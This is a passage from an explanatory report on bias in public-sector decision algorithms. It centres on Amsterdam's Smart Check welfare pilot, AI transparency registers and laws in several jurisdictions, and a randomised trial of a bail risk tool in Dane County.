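The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it considered a needless investigation a burden that all groups should bear equally. It thought the false discovery rate had more to do with efficiency.

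On the chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The applications behind the table included a much larger share of suspicious cases than the city normally received. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group that did not merit investigation, which was 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch ones. Investigators therefore judged that the other 60% and 47% did merit it, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

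The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a tool. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the nationality gap, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise. They did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a common formula for such weights.

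| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group appears worth investigating, so features that merely indicate nationality are less useful to the model. The method works the same way whether the original difference came from prejudiced investigators or real differences between applicants.

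In the city's tests, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the results as permission to go ahead.

However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and this gap grew too. The city had not noticed, because it never checked whether applicants had children. The developers did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

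Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of this kind of problem. He said a tool could produce equal figures for two nationalities and still discriminate against migrant women, for instance, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. It ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the register entry, and April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam. Officials had originally planned to start it in March. The pilot began with a limited set of applicants, so some of these dates may refer to different phases.

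In live use, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had been reversed in the first tests. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number mostly rose. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations prompted by Smart Check were hardly more likely to uncover a problem than those chosen by caseworkers.

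In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. The city council agreed the following April, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final cancellation to the autumn of 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Faults that a datasheet could have stated

Part of the problem was visible in the training data. Past investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged roughly 7% of people. Answering a datasheet's standard question about whether the dataset represents a larger set would have revealed this difference, and would have taken only a simple count.

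The difference matters because a model learns how common the target is as well as what predicts it. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating and the model's scores were accurate across the training data. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 56% chance that an application was worth investigating. If only 7% of new applications are worth investigating, and they otherwise resemble the training cases, the same score means a chance of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

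The real discrepancy may have been smaller or larger, because the 7% is only the share of applications that caseworkers found suspicious, and nobody knows how many of the others contained errors. But the calculation fits what happened in the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low. It considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold.

Another weakness was the model's target, "worth investigating", which was a matter of opinion. The city admitted that the people who classified past cases could interpret it differently. The city consulted a civic AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, whose director, Sennay Ghebreab, warned that the model could reproduce past caseworkers' mistakes about an ethnic group.

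A datasheet with both warnings would have been useful, and the warnings are evidence against blaming the pilot's failure entirely on deployment. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office CBS, quotes a CBS researcher who worked on fair algorithms in consultation with Amsterdam's executive. The researcher concluded that formulas for making an algorithm fairer don't always work, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial dataset.

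The city knew that its target was subjective and still used it. It isn't clear whether the developers also recognised the danger of the unusual mix of cases before the pilot. If they did, they failed to act on what they knew, and a datasheet would have added little. Otherwise, a datasheet might have prevented many of the extra investigations.

The data faults don't readily explain why the gaps reversed, though. The reweighted model was trained on the same past cases throughout, yet the nationality gap nearly disappeared in the tests and came back in the other direction in the pilot.

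### A change between the tests and live use

The people applying for benefits may have changed between the test and the pilot, since the test applications were more than a year old by then. Reweighting is particularly sensitive to such a change because the old files determine the size of the correction. If non-Western applicants differed less from Western ones in 2023 than in the old files, the same correction could go too far and reverse the gap.

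But overcorrection can't easily explain the reversal between men and women. The developers hadn't adjusted for gender, and in the tests the reweighted model was as likely as before to wrongly flag men. The shift towards women appeared only in the pilot, which suggests either a broader change in the applications or some other cause that affected several groups at once.

The investigators' own judgments may explain this, since they determined which flags counted as wrong. In the pilot, Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, just as caseworkers had been. If investigators in live cases were quicker to find fault with men and non-Dutch applicants, more of the flags on women and Dutch applicants would count as wrong, whether a caseworker or the model had raised them. The earlier re-examinations had no consequences, and investigators may have judged those files differently.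 This is a conjecture, but the city could test it by having two investigators assess the same files, with the applicant's name, gender and nationality hidden from one of them.

A datasheet for the old investigations could not have described people who had yet to apply. But if it had recorded how the 15 features were distributed, the city could have used it as a baseline and compared incoming applications with it each month. That comparison would have detected a change in the applicants, but not a change in how investigators judged them. To detect that, the city would have needed records of each investigation during the pilot, including who carried it out.

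### Chance in a small sample

Chance might also explain part of the reversals. If, for example, half of the 1,600 applications came from women, and Smart Check wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men, women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even if the tool treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large, favoring either sex, about 15% of the time.

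The same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance if there were more wrongful flags. If the tool had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would produce such a gap only about 3.5% of the time. The 22% figure is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

Lighthouse Reports divided the applicants in eight ways, including by gender, by citizenship and at three age cutoffs. If the eight comparisons were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one apparently significant gap even if the tool treated everyone equally. The real comparisons overlap, which lowers that chance but also makes several gaps that reverse together weaker evidence than they seem. If many Dutch applicants were women, for example, a few dozen unlucky cases could shift both the gender gap and the citizenship gap.

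Chance could equally have made the reweighted model look less biased in the tests than it was. In that case, the city launched the pilot based on a lucky result, and the model already had the bias that appeared later.

More information about the training data would not settle this. Amsterdam needed a larger pilot, or at least a published result with the number of people in each group and a margin of error. De Koning and others on the team wanted to continue testing for about 12 months. That would have reduced the uncertainty, but more people would have faced investigations prompted by a tool that might be discriminating against them.

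Of these explanations, the data faults best account for the excess flags. The reversed gaps could come from a change in the applications or the investigators, from chance, or from some combination, and the published percentages aren't enough to tell which.

### Limits of the analysis

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. This allowed more outside scrutiny than most welfare tools receive, but it meant trusting the city to report the totals correctly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation. It notes that the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and that the new figures for the reweighted model differ from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain.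 The overall findings were similar.

Another weakness is that unflagged applications counted as correctly cleared if caseworkers also saw no need for an investigation, so an error that both the tool and the caseworkers missed would never appear. Unlike the false positive rate, the false positive share does not depend on this judgement, which is a practical reason to prefer it, as the city did.

Accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers kept screening applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the claim that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period.

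### The city's view

Lighthouse Reports calls the model "both biased and ineffective", but the city judged the pilot less harshly. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two sides may disagree partly because they counted different things. One of the pilot's goals was to lower the *proportion* of false positives. If caseworkers ordered 100 investigations and 55 found nothing, while the tool led to 150 and 78 found nothing, the proportion would fall from 55% to 52%, but 23 more people would face a needless investigation. The two accounts of bias differ less than they seem to, since a real gap in a small sample can be both worrying and inconclusive.

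Groot Wassink considered the uncertainty enough reason to stop. The city had required that Smart Check not discriminate unintentionally, and nobody could be certain that it met this condition. De Zwart had recommended stopping earlier that month, arguing that the city had not shown the tool to be useful enough to justify the risk.

Others doubted that stopping was fairer. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city was returning to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Weeks before the cancellation, city leaders had made a related argument in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office that doesn't mention Smart Check. They wrote that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias, and that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in algorithms.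 They also accepted a recommendation to improve the city's register entries.

The entry for Smart Check was last changed in September 2025 and correctly marks the tool as out of use. But its machine-translated English version still contains the claim that "the developed model treats different groups more equally than it does now", apparently meaning more equally than the city's existing process, and a promise that the city will decide what to do once the pilot is complete. The claim about equality reflects the tests before launch. The entry includes neither the pilot's results nor the reason for the cancellation, so a reader would have to find a newspaper article or the council's records to learn that the promised improvement hadn't clearly materialised.

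The city has since looked for another way to study its caseworkers. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city can't prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. The letter announces a pilot that will add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to try to find out whether bias plays a role. If the city records the results well, it will also have a set of cases that includes people nobody suspected, which Smart Check's developers lacked.

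## Documents and laws that reach beyond the dataset

A datasheet for the training data can't cover a threshold that a manager sets later, or caseworkers who follow the tool's flags more often for one group than for another. A document with a wider scope could remedy this. Researchers, companies and governments have designed several, and a few laws require them or soon will.

### From model cards to public registers

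Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 and recommended that they break down a model's performance by group. At about the same time, researchers at IBM proposed supplier fact sheets for finished AI services, which may combine several models. They based the idea on manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. A system card covers models together with the software and safeguards around them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major language models.

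Governments tend to use two other documents. An agency writes an impact assessment before it launches a tool, stating whom the tool could harm and what the agency will do about it. A public register lists the tools that a government uses, with a short entry for each. The table applies all five documents to the invented city's benefit tool.

| Document | What it could add to a datasheet | What it would probably leave out |
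|---|---|---|
| Model card | False positive rates for groups A and B at several thresholds | The threshold the city chose, and what caseworkers do with a flag |
| Supplier fact sheet | How the supplier tested the complete software and how it handles updates | The city's own applicants and staff |
| System card | How the model, the display and the safeguards work together | How a busy caseworker reacts to the display |
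| Impact assessment | Who could suffer harm, who may override the tool and how applicants can appeal | Whether any of this works as planned |
| Public register | That the tool exists, and which office answers for it | Most of the detail in the other documents |

These documents cover more of the system than a datasheet does, but much of their content is plans and tests from before launch. An impact assessment could warn that caseworkers might drop more of one group's flags than the other's, but the city would write it before that had happened. The city could report the problem later in its register entry if it had recorded the caseworkers' decisions and someone had compared them by group. Even then, it might not report it. Amsterdam had the results of its Smart Check pilot but left them out of its entry.

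Agencies also don't always publish the documents they are supposed to write. A 2019 directive requires Canadian federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for any automated decision system they deploy. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment, although some of the 303 may not have needed one.

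### Canada's register

Das and colleagues mainly studied the AI register that Canada's federal government first published in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. The researchers counted the answers in the fixed fields, then coded the written descriptions for information about the algorithm, the organisation around it and the judgement of the people who use it.

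About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees, but they can still affect other people. Border officials use one called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system. The entry contains almost no information about how officers review its matches, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is only a hint to the officer or automatically leads to a search.

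The rest of the register has the same gap. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many describe tasks in which errors are inevitable, such as classifying documents, without mentioning errors. Nearly a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government had left Chinook out or listed it under another name.

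An agency may train its staff even if the register doesn't mention it, and the researchers examined only the register, not the offices. The form itself may partly explain the missing information. The fields the researchers list include a system's users, developer, capabilities, data sources and results, but not training, error rates or appeals. The government could add questions about these, and the United States has already tried something similar.

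### The American inventories

American federal agencies must list their uses of AI in an inventory, and the government has published a new version each year. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the versions for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The inventory grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611, while the number of questions rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36.

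The inventories have no permanent identification numbers, so the researchers first had to work out which entries described the same tool. They matched identical identifiers and titles, used software to score the similarity of the remaining entries, and had one researcher review the likely pairs. This linked 1,332 entries from 2024, about 62% of that year's inventory, with entries from 2025. They compared answers only where the rules required an answer in both years.

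The inventory improved in some respects. Agencies left fewer required answers blank, and the share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44% in 2023 to 99% in 2025. But the 2025 version dropped two questions that matter for bias: whether the tool could act without direct human involvement, and whether documentation of matters such as performance and intended use was available. In the 2024 inventory, agencies reported that this documentation was complete for only 17% of entries.

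Many of the remaining questions, including those about monitoring, appeals and staff training, applied only to tools that the agency itself classified as "high-impact". Of the matched tools, 272 had been in the equivalent category in 2024. Agencies moved 44 of these, about one in six, out of it in 2025 and so no longer had to answer those questions. They had to justify the change for only 16 of the 44, and gave no reason for 18 of the other 28. Compulsory justifications were often formulaic. The Department of Justice used the same sentence, which restated the official definition, for all 32 of its entries that required one.

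The classifications could also be inconsistent. In 2025, the Office of Justice Programs classified PATTERN, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Other answers changed or disappeared although the question stayed the same. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 the department left the question blank. Nothing in the inventory suggests that the tool had changed, so someone investigating it for bias would learn more from the older entry. Across the inventory, blank answers about demographic details became less common, but the number of entries that named any such details fell from 65 to 36.

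These changes probably reflect agencies' reporting habits more than their tools. For four questions the researchers followed closely, one agency accounted for 89% of the answers that newly appeared and another for 84% of those that disappeared. A blank can also mean an agency is late. Veterans Affairs completed its risk-management answers for most tools after an April 2026 deadline, but a reader of the combined file can't tell a late answer from a missing one.

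Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a visible history of each entry and a stated reason for every reclassification. These measures would cost little compared with running the tools. They would make it harder for an agency to drop an inconvenient answer unnoticed, though they would not by themselves show whether a tool's outcomes are fair.

### California's law on training data

A law can make voluntary documentation mandatory. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content, to publish a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's 12 topics, which include the data's sources, size, types and collection dates, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains personal information. The law covers systems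 available to Californians that have been released or substantially changed since the start of 2022.

A law like this would not have applied to Smart Check, which was not generative AI, or to most of the bail, policing and health tools in earlier sections. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators narrowed the original bill to generative AI after objections from groups that wanted the duty to cover only high-risk systems. They also replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". One of the bill's supporters, the California Labor Federation, had been worried about AI that evaluates workers and job applicants, but many such tools only produce scores, so the narrowed bill would not cover them.

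An employer or benefits office that builds its tool by writing a prompt for a language model can consult a summary of the model's training data, which the law requires the developer to publish. The first summaries would have been little help, because none would let the office predict how the model treats applicants from different groups. Anthropic's is more detailed than Google's and OpenAI's, which are both brief. OpenAI's lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

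xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has asked the courts to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it temporarily, partly because the summaries give people "information necessary to determine whether they will use" a model (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November it had not ruled, and developers still had to comply. LawAI expects the reasoning in the case to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

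### The European Union's wider duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a tool or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. A city that builds and uses its own tool is both. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. These rules would probably cover the invented city's tool.

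| Article | Who must act | Main duty | A fault it might catch in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | One district records errors more strictly |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions, including the tool's accuracy and known risks | The threshold doesn't suit ordinary applications |
| 14 | Provider | Design the tool so that people can understand, monitor and override it | Caseworkers accept flags they can't interpret |
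| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained people with authority to oversee the tool, monitor its use and keep its logs | Caseworkers lack the time or permission to disagree |
| 27 | Public bodies and some other deployers | Assess in advance whom the tool could harm, and plan for oversight and complaints | Immigrants face extra investigations because of the form |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the tool's life | A gap between groups reverses after launch |

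Article 10 covers much the same subject as a datasheet, but it requires the data to be good as well as documented. Training data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", which leaves providers considerable latitude. The article places particular emphasis on bias in feedback loops, where a tool's output influences its future input. Under Article 74, supervisory authorities can demand the training data itself, so they can check more than an applicant or journalist who has only a description of it.

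The other five articles cover much of what critics say a datasheet leaves out, but a city could follow them and still treat people unequally. Articles 14 and 26 are meant to ensure that someone can override the tool. In Kentucky, judges could override the recommendations, and the racial gap in lenient bail grew. To find such a pattern, the city would have to compare overrides by group, but Article 26 requires it to keep only the logs the tool generates automatically, which might include a score but not the caseworker's decision. Article 72 has a related weakness, because a provider that sells its tool to a hundred cities depends largely on them to learn what happened to applicants.

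None of these six duties applies to such tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The main reason for the delay is a shortage of technical standards, which would give providers a recognised way to show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

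Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment more cosmetic than real and argues that it mainly provided more time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, so the complaint is that the EU postponed the rules without fixing them. Someone who thinks the demands are reasonable could also object to the delay, because benefit offices can introduce tools in the meantime without meeting those demands.

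The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states in its preamble that deployers' actions can cause bias, as critics of data-only remedies have long argued. The law had already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive details, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the amendment gives deployers the same permission. This could be one of the most useful changes, because an office can't compare its caseworkers' decisions by ethnicity if it may not record ethnicity.

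Two other changes instead loosen obligations. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. A provider that decides its tool in a high-risk field poses no significant risk can file a simpler entry in the EU's public database, though it must still document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. This exemption deserves close attention because, in the American inventories, the organisation that chose the classification also avoided the harder questions.

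### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 focuses on the results of automated hiring tools rather than descriptions of them. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

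The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so an audit could reveal a disadvantage for Black women that doesn't show in the separate figures. It doesn't require ratios by age or disability.

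The impact ratio has the same limitation as the flag rate in the city's table. It measures how often the tool selects people from each group, but not how many good candidates it rejects or whom the employer hires. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might lead to a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. The rate of compliance is unknown because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law,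 using an exempt tool or not using a tool at all.

Enforcement has not resolved this uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Three gaps between disclosure and protection

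Shen and colleagues explain such disappointments by three gaps, and each has an example in AI law.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. A California legislative committee supported AB 2013 partly to reduce bias. But the law requires developers to disclose where their data came from and roughly how much there is, so even an honest summary would not show how well the data represents a particular group.

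There is an enforcement gap between what the law requires companies to disclose and what they actually disclose. California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, prescribes no standard format and sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules. California's enforcement may prove stronger than this comparison suggests, because its Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law.

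Even an accurate disclosure may not change what people do, a problem called the impact gap. An employer that compared OpenAI's and Google's summaries would find broad categories in both and little reason to prefer either model. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the first disclosures contains enough information to change how companies train their models.

The gaps differ in size from law to law. Local Law 144 has a fairly small specification gap, because comparing selection rates provides at least some evidence about unequal treatment, but its enforcement gap is large. The AI Act has serious penalties and covers more of the whole system than either American law, but no one can judge its impact on high-risk tools until at least 2027.

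### Who uses a disclosure

Disclosure about a decision tool lets other people act on an applicant's behalf, even if the applicant never reads it. This is a stronger argument than the one supporters often make, that disclosure helps people choose, because an applicant for housing benefit can't take the application to a city with a better model. Shen and colleagues recommend that laws serve journalists, academics and nonprofit organisations, who can interpret complicated information for everyone else.

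Several investigations in earlier sections depended on such access. ProPublica could challenge COMPAS because it obtained records from Broward County, and Lum and Isaac could test PredPol's method because the company had published its algorithm. The American inventories, despite their faults, had enough detail for researchers to notice that two offices had classified the same prison tool differently. They also recorded a troubling change in Hurricane Score, a Department of Homeland Security tool that could influence how strict a person's requirements were. The 2024 entry described an established process for contesting an outcome, but according to the 2025 entry, the law precluded appeals. The department retired the tool in July 2026, although there is no evidence that disclosure was the reason.

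Journalists and researchers have taken an interest in the California case. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* names the Center for Investigative Reporting among the organisations planning to support the law in court. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

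The city could run its paired-name test without any information about the training data. That information would be more useful afterwards, for working out why the results differed. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of researchers told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its data, but that isn't quite true for bias in decisions.

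Courts can use disclosures too, but only in limited ways. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant is suing a supplier of hiring software for discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* argues that companies can't assess their own legal exposure from such tools without some transparency. But a summary of training data would give them limited help, because a discrimination case depends heavily on whom the tool rejected. A person suing over a missing summary under California's unfair competition law would have to show that the failure to disclose caused them a financial loss, and could not collect the civil penalties. A frank summary could expose the developer to expensive copyright or privacy claims, and Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

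What an organisation discloses therefore matters as much as whether it discloses anything. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that information about public AI systems is often too technical, too narrowly focused on the model and unconnected to any chance to change a decision. By that standard, a useful register entry would tell a benefit applicant how to contest an investigation and give an investigator error rates by group and the number of successful appeals. Registers rarely request this information. A comparison across 72 countries, cited in the study of the American inventories, found that they share a core of descriptive questions but seldom cover appeals, risks or outside evaluation. The public learned about the bias in Smart Check because journalists asked for test results and Amsterdam agreed to produce them, though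 no register entry required it to.

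## How to evaluate the whole system

Amsterdam could disclose Smart Check's error rates because it had the data to calculate them. An office that has never compared outcomes by group has no such figures to disclose, even if a register or law requires them. To get them, it has to study the tool together with the staff who use it and what happens to applicants.

### Nine steps and what they need

The table applies one way of doing this to the invented city.

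| Step | What the city needs | What a datasheet for the case files could add |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision and the people affected | A list of everything that can follow from a flag | Which groups are missing from the files |
| Draw the system's boundary | A written list of what the evaluation includes and leaves out | Which earlier decisions shaped the files |
| Fix outcomes and fairness measures in advance | A dated plan that states the largest acceptable gap between groups | What investigators meant by "error found" |
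| Measure the existing process | Caseworkers' past decisions and a random sample of applications | How caseworkers chose whom to investigate |
| Test without consequences | Recent applications, and investigators who can't see the scores | Typical incomes, rents and households, for comparison with new applicants |
| Compare in live use | Legal permission, random assignment and enough applicants | Very little |
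| Record overrides | A log of every decision, including those on unflagged applications | A list of questions for documenting the log |
| Interview those affected | Interpreters, payment for people's time and a promise that answers won't affect benefits | Very little |
| Monitor, with a rule for stopping | Regular figures for each group, and an official with the power to switch the tool off | A baseline for spotting a change in applicants |

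The decision to evaluate is whether to investigate someone, since a score alone changes nothing for an applicant. If investigators also freeze payments while they work, the evaluation should include the freeze and the children and landlords who go without the money. A workable boundary for the system includes anything the city controls that could change an outcome it measures, such as the application form, the threshold, caseworkers' workloads and appeals, but not local rents.

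The city should choose its measures before it sees any results. The false positive rate can be higher for one group while the false discovery rate is higher for another, and an official facing a launch date may prefer the measure that makes the system look fairer. The plan also has to state how large a gap between groups is tolerable, because no pilot can prove that a gap is exactly zero. Amsterdam required that Smart Check not discriminate unintentionally, but that condition gave no figure.

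To measure the existing process, the city has to investigate some applications that nobody suspected. If investigators check 500 applications chosen at random and find errors in 60, about 12% of all applications contain errors, give or take 3 percentage points. The city can't get that estimate from the old files, because caseworkers chose which applications to investigate. The random sample also gives some idea of which errors caseworkers miss, and in which group.

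In a test without consequences, the tool scores new applications while caseworkers work as before, without seeing the scores. Investigators then re-examine some applications flagged by the tool, some picked by caseworkers and some that neither selected, without knowing which is which. The city could discover an unsuitable threshold this way before anyone faces a needless home visit, but it wouldn't learn how caseworkers react to the scores.

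### The bail trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested that reaction with a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail hearings. The PSA uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history but not race or gender. It rates the risk that someone will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning if the risk of violent crime is high. A formula combines these with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond" (release on a promise to return). The judge can ignore the recommendation.

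In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors couldn't see the pending numbers, so they couldn't steer a case into either group. Random assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

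The most detailed analyses use interim data on 1,891 people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations:

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
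| Judge harsher than the tool | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Disagreement fell from 30.1% to 24.5% when the judge saw the PSA. But some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, so the overall share of signature bonds stayed at about 75%.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better. The court can count people who received a signature bond and then committed a crime, but not people who were given cash bail needlessly, because nobody knows what they would have done without it.

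Random assignment offers a way round this problem. Let s be the share of arrested people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of them receives either a signature bond or needless cash bail, so

share given needless cash bail = s − share given a signature bond who commit no new crime

People were randomly assigned to the two halves of the trial, so s should be about the same in both and cancel out when a researcher subtracts one half from the other. In Imai and colleagues' counts, the last term was 52.4% without the PSA and 53.1% with it, which implies that needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share of people who received a signature bond and then committed a crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. Adding the two changes gives 1.7 points fewer mistakes, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

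Ben-Michael and colleagues developed this method. For the 2025 version of their paper, they refined it, applied it to slightly updated data, and found no significant improvement overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants separately.

They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in 25%. The tool alone would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail, including on non-white defendants. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad the county considers needless cash bail compared with a release followed by a crime. The judge alone did better if needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the data didn't clearly show which was better.

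### Race and gender in the trial

Imai and colleagues' counts also give the share of each group that had to pay cash bail:

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% of 196 | 16.2% of 204 |
| Men | 26.4% of 747 | 28.2% of 744 |
| Non-white people | 27.3% of 447 | 26.3% of 441 |
| White people | 23.4% of 496 | 25.0% of 507 |

The gap between men and women was 5.5 points without the PSA and 12.0 points with it. If the PSA had no effect on the gap, chance would still produce a change at least this large about 14% of the time. When Imai and colleagues compared men and women at similar estimated levels of risk, and defined risk by violent crime, they found that the gap widened by a statistically significant amount at some levels. That analysis assumes that the data include everything relevant that the judge knew, but defence lawyers sometimes mentioned a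 job or family ties that weren't in the data. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, the PSA's estimated effects on the judge's decisions stayed broadly similar, but those for women became very uncertain, particularly for violent crime. They claim only suggestive evidence that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and harsher ones for high-risk men.

The racial gap appears to have narrowed, from 3.9 points to 1.3, but a change of this size could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues tested for racial differences only among men, because the data included just 154 non-white women, and found no significant effect.

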